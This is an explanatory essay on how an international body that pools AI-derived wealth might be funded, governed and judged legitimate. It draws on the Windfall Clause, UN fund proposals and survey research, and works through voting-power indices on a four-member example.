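# Voting power and legitimacy in an international body controlling AI wealth

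## What a body controlling AI wealth would hold and decide

An international body controlling AI wealth would collect part of the income from artificial intelligence, then invest it or pay it out as its member states jointly decided. No such body exists on any large scale. We can learn how one might work from written proposals, though most give little institutional detail, and from the international funds and banks that already pool governments' money for vaccines, disease control, climate projects and development lending.

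AI wealth means the profits, company shares, tax revenue and other income that come from developing and selling AI. So far it comes from very few countries. An AI-leading state hosts companies that build the most advanced systems. In 2026 these states are mainly the United States and China. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) also identified these two as the leaders, but noted that firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing the same capabilities. An AI-lagging state mostly uses AI that others build and earns little from building it.

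A pooled fund is money from several contributors that they keep together and spend by common decision. A contributor pays in more than it receives, and a recipient does the reverse. An AI-lagging state could be a contributor, and an AI-leading state could be a recipient. Finland builds little frontier AI but already gives to a small UN digital fund. China hosts some of the leading developers, but the World Bank still classed it as a middle-income country in 2023, so it could plausibly argue for either role.

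Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, distinguish three kinds of international benefit sharing. States or companies can share the ingredients of AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. They can share access to finished systems, through lower prices or freely downloadable models. Or they can share the financial proceeds, as a body controlling AI wealth does. Recipients can spend cash on computing, clinics or anything else. Cash also puts fewer dangerous capabilities into new hands than chips or models would, but somebody has to give it up.

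### How money could reach the body

Companies could pledge the AI wealth. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known plan of this sort, a binding promise by an AI firm to donate a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The firm signs before it has any serious prospect of earning that much.

The firm's payment is calculated like an income tax with rising brackets, but the brackets are set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The firm owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent on profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profit between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the firm keeps at least half of every extra dollar it earns.

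O'Keefe and colleagues worked through a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they put world product at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Slice of profit | Size of slice | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $268 billion | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| $2.68 trillion to $5 trillion | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
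| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The duty comes to a little under a tenth of the firm's profit, and nearly all of it falls in the 20 per cent bracket. Any firm in that bracket owes 0.2 × profit − 0.00191 × world product. If the world economy in the example were $100 trillion larger and the firm's profit the same, the firm would owe $191 billion less, because the Clause bases the duty on a firm's profit relative to the world economy rather than on profit alone.

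World product is now somewhat above $100 trillion a year, which puts the lowest line a little above $100 billion of annual profit. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, and a few other technology companies now earn profits of about that size. Whether a given firm is over the line in a given year depends on details the 2019 paper left open, such as which measure of profit counts. Even a firm over the line would owe little at these profits. A firm with $150 billion of profit in a $120 trillion world economy would owe 1 per cent of the $30 billion above the line, or $300 million, and it would reach the 20 per cent rate only at $1.2 trillion of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the early payments to be small. These payments were meant to show that signatories intended to be bound, and to test the system before large sums were at stake.

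The pledge is cheap only while the windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit and then owing $488 billion every year for ever. Discounting at 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at about $649 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (A standard perpetuity calculation on the same inputs gives nearer $1.1 billion, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Their legal case depends on this low figure, because American courts give directors wide latitude over donations and judge them by what they could expect at the time. If the chance were 10 per cent, the expected cost would be ten times as high. A company that already expected very large profits would be promising something expensive, and its shareholders would have better grounds to object.

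OpenAI, the one large firm that tried something similar, seems to have found it hard to sustain. It began with a cap on investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit organisation, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors, as Dennis and colleagues noted.

Company shares are another possible source. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could buy stakes in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The stakes would gain value roughly as AI companies did, so they would pay most in futures where AI had disrupted the most jobs and industries, but they would lose value if those companies faltered. Unlike cash donations, shares also usually carry votes in the company.

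The obvious objection to the Windfall Clause is that governments should tax windfall profits and let elected legislatures spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but reply that a pledge needs only the consent of individual firms, and that money from a pledge can go to people anywhere, while most taxes stay inside the country that levies them. The simplest way to share tax revenue abroad, which Dennis and colleagues point to, is for a state that leads in AI to tax AI profits and raise its foreign aid. The record on aid is discouraging, as only five of 31 rich OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

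Unless states let an international body tax companies directly, tax revenue would reach it as government contributions, the usual source of money for international funds. Legislatures in AI-leading states would therefore decide whether most AI wealth reached a common pool, except where companies had already made binding commitments to contribute.

### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The plan with the most official backing is also modest. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, lays out a Global Fund for AI with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help countries with almost no AI capacity acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data, models and national strategy. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding, and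 all contributions would be voluntary. Technology platforms, for example, might donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the top rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of such transactions.

Guterres repeated the call at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). Such a fund would collect donations, but it would have no claim on AI profits and would own no AI companies.

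Existing UN money in this field is far smaller. The Digital Cooperation Fund is a UN pooled fund that opened in 2023. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), lists total commitments of $8.6 million as of March 2026, about 1/350 of Guterres's target. The donors are three private organisations and nine states, including Germany, Italy and Saudi Arabia but not the United States or China. The fund mostly pays for cooperation itself, such as support for the UN's new scientific panel on AI, so it is weak evidence of how states would behave in a body that controlled substantial wealth.

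The largest sums are in national proposals. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill for a public investment fund that would own half of every sizeable AI company. Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A firm with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million to the government, halving its existing owners' stake. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated the holding at $7 trillion at current valuations. The bill would let the government spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, which at that valuation is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person in the country.

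The bill's findings attribute AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and say that the wealth must benefit humanity, but the payments would go to the American people. The reason for sharing therefore covers more people than the payments do. The government of a state that lags in AI could quote the findings almost word for word when asking Congress for a share.

Other American proposals are also limited to one country. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas that the company calls early and exploratory. One is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, as Noema reported in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. President Trump has also discussed government stakes in AI firms, but the White House had published no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI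 Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In late August, that report still described the Sanders plan as a bill. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) compares these ideas with Norway's oil fund, which invests a budget surplus. The United States runs a deficit, so economists warn that it would be borrowing to invest. Zuckerman also suspects that AI companies may like the idea because a government that owns part of them has a reason to shield them from regulation and competition.

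Setting up one of these funds would probably make an international fund harder to create, because legislators who had promised the dividends to their own voters would have to take some back to share abroad. Other proposals start at the international level. Under an "Intelsat for AGI", for example, states would jointly own an AI developer, as they once jointly owned a satellite operator.

### Who does what inside a fund

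Most large international funds divide their work among five parts, though the names vary. An assembly of all the members meets rarely and approves the broadest matters. A board of perhaps twenty or thirty people meets several times a year and makes most of the funding decisions. A secretariat of permanent staff prepares proposals for the board and manages grants. A trustee, often the World Bank, holds the money and releases it on the board's instruction. Implementing agencies, which may be government ministries, UN bodies or charities, carry out the funded projects.

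The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, shows how these fit together. National stakeholders draw up a programme through a coordinating committee in their country, and an independent panel of experts reviews it. The fund then ties its payments to targets agreed in advance, and an inspector general looks for misuse. Its board includes donor governments, governments that run the programmes, charities, companies and affected communities. Guterres cited this fund as a model, but his outline is simpler: an administrative agent; a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of beneficiaries; technical panels; and an advisory group for smaller donors and civil society. He does not mention an assembly in which every state has a seat.

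Whatever the organs, voting in them settles four questions.

In a voluntary fund, members have little to vote on about who pays, since each contributor sets its own amount. Under a Windfall Clause, the contract fixes the rates. Votes affect contributions only if members can change what others owe, and contributors then have reason to care a great deal about how many votes recipients hold.

A fund that spends the gifts it receives within four years has few investment decisions to make, but a body that owns shares must keep deciding how to invest its assets and how to vote those shares. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's half of each company and choose as many directors as that half allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's financial interests. An international body with such a holding would give AI-lagging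 states a say in how the leading AI companies are run, and AI-leading states might mind that more than losing the money.

Dennis and colleagues ask whether states should get equal shares of the wealth, whether shares should follow population, and whether the poorest should come first. If the Windfall Clause's $488 billion were divided equally among the 193 members of the UN, each would get about $2.5 billion. That is some $250,000 per person in Tuvalu, which has roughly 10,000 people, and less than $2 per person in India. If the same sum were divided by present population, everyone would get about $60, so India would get around $86 billion and Tuvalu about $600,000.

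The fourth question is who may change the rules, since anyone with enough votes to amend the body's charter can reopen the other three. The American bill leaves this power with Congress, which could redirect the payments by passing an ordinary law. An international body would need its own amendment rule. Contributors would want to know whether their obligations could grow after they joined, and recipients would want to know whether their share could shrink.

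## What makes an international body legitimate, and to whom

An international fund will sometimes decide against a member's wishes, and it can't survive if members only honour the decisions they like. Legitimacy gives the losing side a reason to comply. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and attaching costs or benefits to compliance. A fund has no police, so it rules mostly by attaching conditions to money. In the sociological sense, also called perceived legitimacy, a body is legitimate if people widely believe that it has the right to rule.

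People can believe an institution has the right to govern when it does not. During the sanctions on Iraq that began in the 1990s, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the UN's overseers did not follow the UN's own accountability procedures. Before investigators reported in 2005, anyone who judged the programme by its published rules would have thought much better of it than it deserved.

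A body can also have the right to decide without people believing that it does. Suppose a fund follows its rules and reaches the people it should, but most voters in a contributing country think officials steal the money. The fund would still have the right to decide, but it might lose its budget.

Buchanan and Keohane say that a legitimate body gives people "content-independent" reasons to comply, meaning reasons that hold whatever they think of the particular rule. For example, a contributor that sees a fund as legitimate, and not merely useful, pays its pledge in full even after losing a vote on how to spend the money.

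### Consent of states

By the simplest standard, a body is legitimate if states consented to create it through the recognised procedures of international law. Any AI fund with a properly ratified treaty would meet this standard.

Buchanan and Keohane reject this test. Many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, and a government with no right to speak for its people cannot pass that right on to a fund. They argue that counting only democracies helps, but not enough. Staying out of the World Trade Organization would harm a weak democracy so much that its membership is hardly voluntary, and a democracy that lags in AI and has no other source of AI income would be in much the same position with an AI fund. Voters' influence also weakens as it passes through a legislature, a minister, a board member and the fund's staff. And democratic governments answer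 to their own citizens, so a fund that only they controlled might neglect the poorest people it was meant to serve.

Defenders of consent can reply that it protects weak states from strong ones, even if some of the governments it protects are oppressive. If a fund needs every state's agreement, powerful states can't write the rules alone. Buchanan and Keohane answer that requiring every state's consent gives tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. They add that weak states are the majority in most international bodies, and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside these bodies than from powerful states dominating them.

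That answer works better against a unanimity rule than against consent itself. A voluntary fund can open with whichever states sign, so a government that refuses excludes only itself and, unfortunately, the people living under it. No state holds a veto, and none has to obey rules it never accepted. Consent is harder to rely on once members can raise each other's dues by vote, because a state's signature at the founding is weak evidence that it agrees with what the body does ten years later.

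Buchanan and Keohane still give consent a role, though a smaller one. They presume that a body is illegitimate if it lacks the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. Contributors to most funds already give something like ongoing consent, since they decide whether to pay again at each replenishment, a periodic round of pledges. Recipients have no comparable opportunity, because a poor country that turns down its next grant hurts itself far more than it hurts the fund.

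On this view, China's consent would add little to the body's right to rule because China is a one-party state, but without China the body would lack one of the two main sources of AI wealth.

An international body could bypass governments and give every person in the world an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane think this is unworkable for now because there is no worldwide political community, free press or civil society to support elections on that scale. They also saw no global consensus that any form of world government was needed. Ordinary people may be more open to the idea than that suggests. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, ran a survey experiment with more than 42,000 people. The economist Adrien Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, counts it among the surveys that reveal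 worldwide support for a democratic world government on global issues. But public support wouldn't by itself create the political community, free press and civil society that global elections would need.

### Fair procedure and good results

Other theorists judge a body more by how it works and what it achieves than by who signed its charter. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems for the people. A fund whose board represented everyone would have input legitimacy, but little output legitimacy if its clinics stood empty. A foundation run by one competent billionaire alone might have plenty of output legitimacy despite having no input legitimacy.

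Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the EU, later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials handle decisions between the vote and the result. For a fund, that covers how staff choose projects, how much they disclose and whether managers' friends win contracts. A fund could divide votes fairly among its members and make grants that do some good, yet still have a corrupt process for awarding them.

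Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, object that researchers who follow Scharpf tend to equate procedure with democracy and results with effectiveness. Procedures can also be effective, as when a board decides promptly, and results can be democratic, as when election monitors strengthen a country's democracy. The three researchers therefore assess both procedures and results by whether they are democratic, technocratic (expert and efficient) or fair, which gives six qualities that people might care about.

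Contributors to an AI fund will probably tend to defend it by its results, and recipients to criticise it for its procedures. Scharpf's distinction between the two doesn't settle how far good results make up for poor procedures, or the reverse.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

States disagree about whether AI wealth should be divided equally among countries, divided by population or given to the poorest first. If each state accepted only a fund that used the formula it thought just, no fund would get enough support to operate. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want a standard of legitimacy that is easier to meet than justice and that people with different moral views could share.

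Buchanan and Keohane first require minimal moral acceptability, meaning that a body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. A fund would fail this test if it kept paying for data centres on land that police had cleared by beating the residents, but not if it merely declined to pay for a country's hospitals. They use the term "duty dumping" for assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. People would probably often make this assumption about a rich new AI fund.

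The next criterion is comparative benefit. A body must do the job that justified creating it, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching wouldn't be too expensive or disruptive. For the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed, the alternative might be to give the money to an existing development bank, or straight to poor households. The fund's supporters would need to explain why it was worth setting up, but they wouldn't have to show that it was the best possible arrangement.

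Institutional integrity requires a body's conduct to match its declared procedures and goals reasonably well. Oil-for-Food fell far short of this standard. Buchanan and Keohane also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, relaxed its enforcement in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI fund that promised to allocate money by need and then favoured its largest contributor's allies would have the same defect.

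A body's claim to legitimacy grows as it meets more of these criteria, and meets them more fully. Failing one isn't always fatal. A fund without much integrity might still deserve support if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse. Outsiders often can't check any of this directly, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest a proxy: if a body persistently withholds the information that outsiders would need to judge it, they should presume that it is illegitimate. (Audit and complaint bodies exist partly to get that information out.)

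Buchanan and Keohane's standard is much less help in deciding how to allocate votes. They admit that a body could avoid violating basic rights while rich countries dominated it and took an unjustifiably large share of the benefits. Because people disagree about what fairness would require instead, Buchanan and Keohane don't prescribe a rule. They ask that both members and outsiders be able to challenge the body's goals and the terms on which it is held accountable. This would rule out a corrupt or secretive AI fund, but an honest fund could pass whether it allocated votes in proportion to money contributed or gave each state one vote.

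### Whose opinion counts

The opinion of contributing governments matters most directly because they can stop paying, and they have to justify the payments to taxpayers. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports that in 2023, 62 per cent of respondents in the United States and four European countries wanted more foreign aid, but only 17 per cent wanted it unconditionally. Among the 45 per cent who set conditions, 73 per cent wanted to be sure the money would reach people in need, 67 per cent wanted recipient countries to comply with climate targets and human rights, and 48 per cent wanted other rich countries to give more too.

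Recipient governments may see those conditions differently. A rule that reassures a taxpayer in Ohio can look to a finance minister in Accra like foreigners running the budget. Recipients who think AI wealth belongs partly to all of humanity will also dislike being expected to act as grateful beneficiaries. Buchanan and Keohane's main complaint about the World Bank is that it has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, while giving the people its decisions affect no meaningful part in making them.

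A seat for a state gives no voice to people its government does not represent, such as the subjects of a dictatorship or a persecuted minority. If the fund pays only governments, these people may receive none of the money, and if it pays households directly, their rulers may block the payments. Voters in rich countries might accept either method. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, a 2026 paper, reports a survey from early that year in which 73.5 per cent of respondents in OECD countries supported rich countries giving 0.5 per cent of GDP to the governments of poor countries. Support was essentially the same when the money went directly to poor people.

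### What raises public confidence

Dellmuth and colleagues tested their six qualities on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Randomly chosen groups of around 820 people each read a sentence that attributed one quality to an international organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the experiment three times, on the UN's work on security, its work on climate, and the IMF.

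| Quality in the sentence | Rise in confidence, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decision-making | 0.256 |

All six effects are statistically significant when the three rounds are taken together, but that doesn't mean they differ reliably from one another. The largest is about the size of the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues think the effects would be larger outside an experiment, because people would meet the information repeatedly. The effects might also be smaller, because people would hear critics too. One sentence about a hypothetical situation raised people's confidence without any change in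 the UN or the IMF, so an AI fund could also raise confidence through good publicity without changing how it works.

Equal say, the quality that bears on voting, had the smallest effect (last row). Of the three bodies, the IMF is the most like a fund, and every quality except equal say significantly raised confidence in it. (The separate analyses used smaller groups, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.) However, Dellmuth and colleagues cite work by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. Both could be true, since people tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good. A veto for powerful states may reduce public confidence in a fund even if equal votes would do little to raise it.

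In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May...*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) tested whether voters would mind if other countries could outvote theirs. They described a "Global Climate Conference" of about 190 countries to 1,600 Germans and 1,600 Americans, randomly varying whether it decided by consensus or majority, and whether its decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved. They then asked whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should go on making decisions.

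Neither change made a significant difference on average, although respondents in both countries understood that automatic implementation meant less national control. Americans also saw that majority voting meant less national control, but Germans did not. The estimates are imprecise. At the 95 per cent confidence level, Anderson and colleagues could not rule out a difference in agreement between the strongest and weakest versions of the conference of 13 percentage points in the United States or 15 in Germany. An AI fund that could raise its members' dues by majority vote might therefore escape a public backlash, but the experiment is weak evidence for that, especially because it didn't tell respondents what the decisions would cost them.

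### Public support for sharing wealth across borders

In their 2023 surveys of 8,000 people, Fabre and colleagues described a worldwide cap on carbon emissions in which companies would buy permits at auction and the proceeds would fund an equal payment to every adult on Earth. They explained that the average person in a rich country would lose money. Fifty-four per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans supported the scheme.

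To test whether people were just giving the answer that sounded decent, the researchers showed some respondents a list of policies and others the same list with the climate scheme added. Respondents said only how many policies they supported, so nobody had to reveal a view on any one of them. The difference between the two groups' average counts put support at 62 per cent overall, against 65 per cent when the researchers asked directly, a gap small enough to be chance. But support fell by 11 percentage points, to around half, among Americans who first read six arguments against the scheme and three in favour. An AI fund would face an organised campaign against it, quite possibly paid for by AI companies.

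In the same surveys, 58 per cent of Americans and 71 per cent of Europeans who had an opinion supported making a country's voting rights in the UN and IMF proportional to its population. The question called this a way to "democratize" these institutions, which probably raised support. Typically, about a quarter of answers on each policy in the survey were indifferent. If that held here, about 44 per cent of all Americans asked supported the change. Some of them might have hesitated if they had realised that India would have about four times as many votes as the United States.

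Fabre's 2025 survey covered 12,001 people in eleven high-income countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Among respondents who were not indifferent, 64 per cent accepted an income tax on the world's richest 3 per cent that would put 5 per cent of world income towards reducing poverty in poorer countries. Fabre also varied which countries would join a tax on wealth above $1 million, with 30 per cent of the revenue going to low-income countries. Acceptance was 74 per cent if all other countries took part, and 68 per cent if only some did, including Brazil and European countries but not the United States or China. Voters elsewhere might back an AI fund that the two leading AI states had refused to join, though it would have much less AI wealth to share.

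### What surveys cannot show about governments

In Fabre's survey, about 70 per cent of people with an opinion accepted that developed countries should give at least 0.7 per cent of GDP in foreign aid, but very few of those countries gave that much in 2023.

Part of the explanation is that voters rarely think about global inequality. It almost never came up when Fabre asked people to write about their concerns and about neglected issues. When respondents chose between imaginary candidates' programmes, adding a tax on millionaires that partly funded poor countries made a programme 4 percentage points more likely to win. That effect is comparable to those of many domestic policies, but a politician who ignored global inequality would lose little.

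Governments may also misjudge their voters. The median respondent underestimated support for the climate scheme in their own country by 16 points. Fabre and colleagues suggest that policymakers make the same mistake. This hypothesis is plausible, but they surveyed no policymakers. If it is right, publishing these results could make a fund easier to agree on, but publicity will change little if governments already know what voters think and have other reasons to refuse.

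Governments may well have objections that surveys of their citizens don't capture. The United States could worry about giving foreign states votes over its companies, or about paying into a fund that helped a rival, and no survey of taxpayers measures how much those concerns would matter to its negotiators. Recipient governments could object to conditions that their citizens would welcome. In undemocratic states, policy is even less closely tied to public opinion. Fabre had to cut or reword some questions in Russia because the survey company censored them in advance, and the Russian government would not need to follow the answers to the rest.

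## Why a share of the votes is not the same as voting power

A finance ministry weighing up a new fund will probably ask what percentage of the votes it would hold. This is its vote share, and it is easy to work out from the fund's charter. Voting power, meaning how often a member's vote can change the result, is harder to see. It depends on everyone else's votes and on the majority threshold, the percentage of votes that a proposal needs to pass. (The IMF confuses matters by using "voting power" to mean vote share, as Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, points out.)

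Suppose a fund has four members and 100 votes. A, B and C are contributors with 40, 20 and 25 votes. D stands for the recipients, who hold 15 votes between them and always vote together. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, one side always has enough to act, however the members divide. If it needs two thirds, B and C together form a blocking minority. Their 45 votes are too few to pass a proposal, but they leave A and D with only 55, which is also too few. A has a veto, meaning it can stop any decision alone, because the other three have only 60 votes.

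### Counting swings

The usual measure of voting power is the normalised Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965. Lionel Penrose had worked out the basic idea in 1946, according to *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007). A coalition is a group of members voting yes, and it wins if it has enough votes. A member has a swing in each winning coalition that would lose if that member left. A member's index is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings for all members.

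When a proposal needs more than half the votes, A and B win with 60. They lose if either one leaves, so each gets a swing. A, B and C win with 85. They still win if B leaves (65 votes) or C leaves (60 votes), but they lose if A leaves (45 votes), so only A gets a swing.

The table below repeats this for every coalition that wins under at least one of four rules. The last rule requires more than half the votes and D's consent. Each cell lists the members whose departure would make the coalition lose.

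| Coalition | Votes | More than half | At least two thirds | At least 85% | More than half, plus D's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60 | A, B | loses | loses | loses |
| A, C | 65 | A, C | loses | loses | loses |
| A, D | 55 | A, D | loses | loses | A, D |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | loses | loses | B, C, D |
| A, B, C | 85 | A | A, B, C | A, B, C | loses |
| A, B, D | 75 | A | A, B, D | loses | A, D |
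| A, C, D | 80 | A | A, C, D | loses | A, D |
| All four | 100 | nobody | A | A, B, C | D |

In the simple-majority column A has six swings and the others have two each, so A has 6/12 of the power. The same sum for each column gives the Banzhaf indices:

| Member | Vote share | More than half | At least two thirds | At least 85% | More than half, plus D's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 40% | 33.3% | 30% |
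| B | 20% | 16.7% | 20% | 33.3% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 16.7% | 20% | 33.3% | 10% |
| D | 15% | 16.7% | 20% | 0% | 50% |

C has ten more votes than D but no more power under a simple majority. Either one can join A to form a majority, and neither can outvote A without both B and the other. If a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, D has no power, because A, B and C can reach that threshold without D, and D can't make up the difference if any of them is missing.

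Luxembourg was in D's position from 1958 to 1972, when it had one vote in the council of the six countries that founded what became the EU. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* shows that a decision needed 12 votes and every other country had an even number. The others' votes could therefore never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

Vote share and voting power can also move in opposite directions. Petróczy cites a 1980 paper by Dreyer and Schotter on a change to the IMF's votes that cut the vote shares of 38 countries but raised their Banzhaf indices.

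The index can also mislead, because members' scores always add up to 100 per cent. B has two swings whether the threshold is a simple majority, two thirds or 85 per cent, yet its index doubles from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, only because A and D lose swings.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different measure in 1954. They imagined the members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes first give the coalition enough to win. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

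Four members can line up in 24 orders. Under a simple majority, the Shapley-Shubik index gives the same percentages as the Banzhaf index. At two thirds, A is pivotal in 12 of the 24 orders, which gives it 50 per cent instead of the 40 per cent it has under Banzhaf, and the others drop to 16.7 per cent each. The results differ because the Banzhaf index counts A's swing in the coalition of all four once, like any other swing, while the Shapley-Shubik index counts all six orders in which A arrives last. A's swing in a coalition of three accounts for only two orders.

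The two indices differ much more when a fund has one large member and many small ones. In Petróczy's example, one member has 20 per cent of the votes, 200 others share the rest equally, and decisions need a simple majority. The large member has 97.7 per cent of the power by Banzhaf's measure and 24.9 per cent by Shapley and Shubik's.

The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that Shapley and Shubik's approach suits contests in which the winners divide a prize among themselves. He thought most collective decisions are instead about whether to take actions whose consequences for each member are already fixed. A body controlling AI wealth would make both kinds of decision. Choosing who gets the money is close to dividing a prize, but choosing how to vote the fund's shares in an AI company is not. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, prefers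 Banzhaf's index, partly because it fitted independent evidence about shareholder voting in companies and the Shapley-Shubik index did not. That is some reason to use Banzhaf's index by default, though it doesn't settle which index to use for votes on who gets the money.

### The power to start a decision and the power to stop one

Coleman also thought that a single number for each member hid the difference between the power to start an action and the power to stop one. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, illustrates this with a fire alarm. Anyone in a building can set off the alarm, so each person has complete power to start the action and almost no power to stop it. A member with a veto may have complete power to stop an action but little power to start one.

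Coleman proposed three measures. In the example, each of the four members can vote yes or no, which makes 16 possible outcomes.

- The power of the body to act is the number of winning coalitions divided by all possible outcomes.
- A member's power to prevent action is its swings divided by the number of winning coalitions.
- A member's power to initiate action is its swings divided by the number of losing coalitions.

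| Rule | Body's power to act | A: stop | A: start | D: stop | D: start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| At least two thirds | 25% | 100% | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| At least 85% | 12.5% | 100% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| More than half, plus D's consent | 31% | 60% | 27% | 100% | 45% |

Raising the threshold to two thirds gives A a veto but cuts its power to start a decision by more than half. John Maynard Keynes raised this problem in 1943, when the United States wanted a threshold that would give it a veto in the planned IMF. Leech recounts that Keynes warned the same threshold would let small groups of countries block American proposals.

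Governments seem to accept that trade-off. Machover observes that EU states have cared considerably more about blocking decisions than about getting them passed. In an AI fund, this preference would make more sense for a contributor than for a recipient. If the board can't agree on a grant, the contributors lose little, but the recipient doesn't get its clinic or data centre.

The consent rule raises D's power to start a decision from 25 to 45 per cent, but it doesn't let D pass anything new. All five coalitions that win under the consent rule also win under an ordinary majority. The figure rises because three coalitions that could previously act without D (A and B, A and C, and all three contributors together) now need its vote. D therefore gains only the power to refuse. It can hold up a package until the terms improve, but it still can't get a grant past A unless both B and C agree. The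 same applies to real boards that require separate majorities of contributors and recipients.

### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

A higher voting threshold makes agreement slower and harder because more states must consent. It also lowers the risk that a majority will exploit the other states, because it can outvote fewer of them. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, call the difficulty of reaching agreement decision costs and the risk of exploitation exploitation costs.

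In the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent of international bodies used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review. Posner and Sykes find all the main systems unsatisfactory. They attribute this more to the difficulty of designing a rule that is both efficient and protective than to the great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so a state would pay heavily to dominate an issue it cares little about. They concede that this may be too unusual to adopt soon. A fund meant to help poor states would also have to stop rich ones from buying more votes.

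A higher threshold doesn't protect every member, either. In the example, three winning coalitions leave D out under a simple majority. At two thirds, only A, B and C together can win without D, and they can still do so at 85 per cent. Raising the threshold from two thirds to 85 per cent halves the number of winning coalitions, gives B and C vetoes, and removes all of D's influence. Recipients should be suspicious of anyone who offers them a very high threshold as a safeguard.

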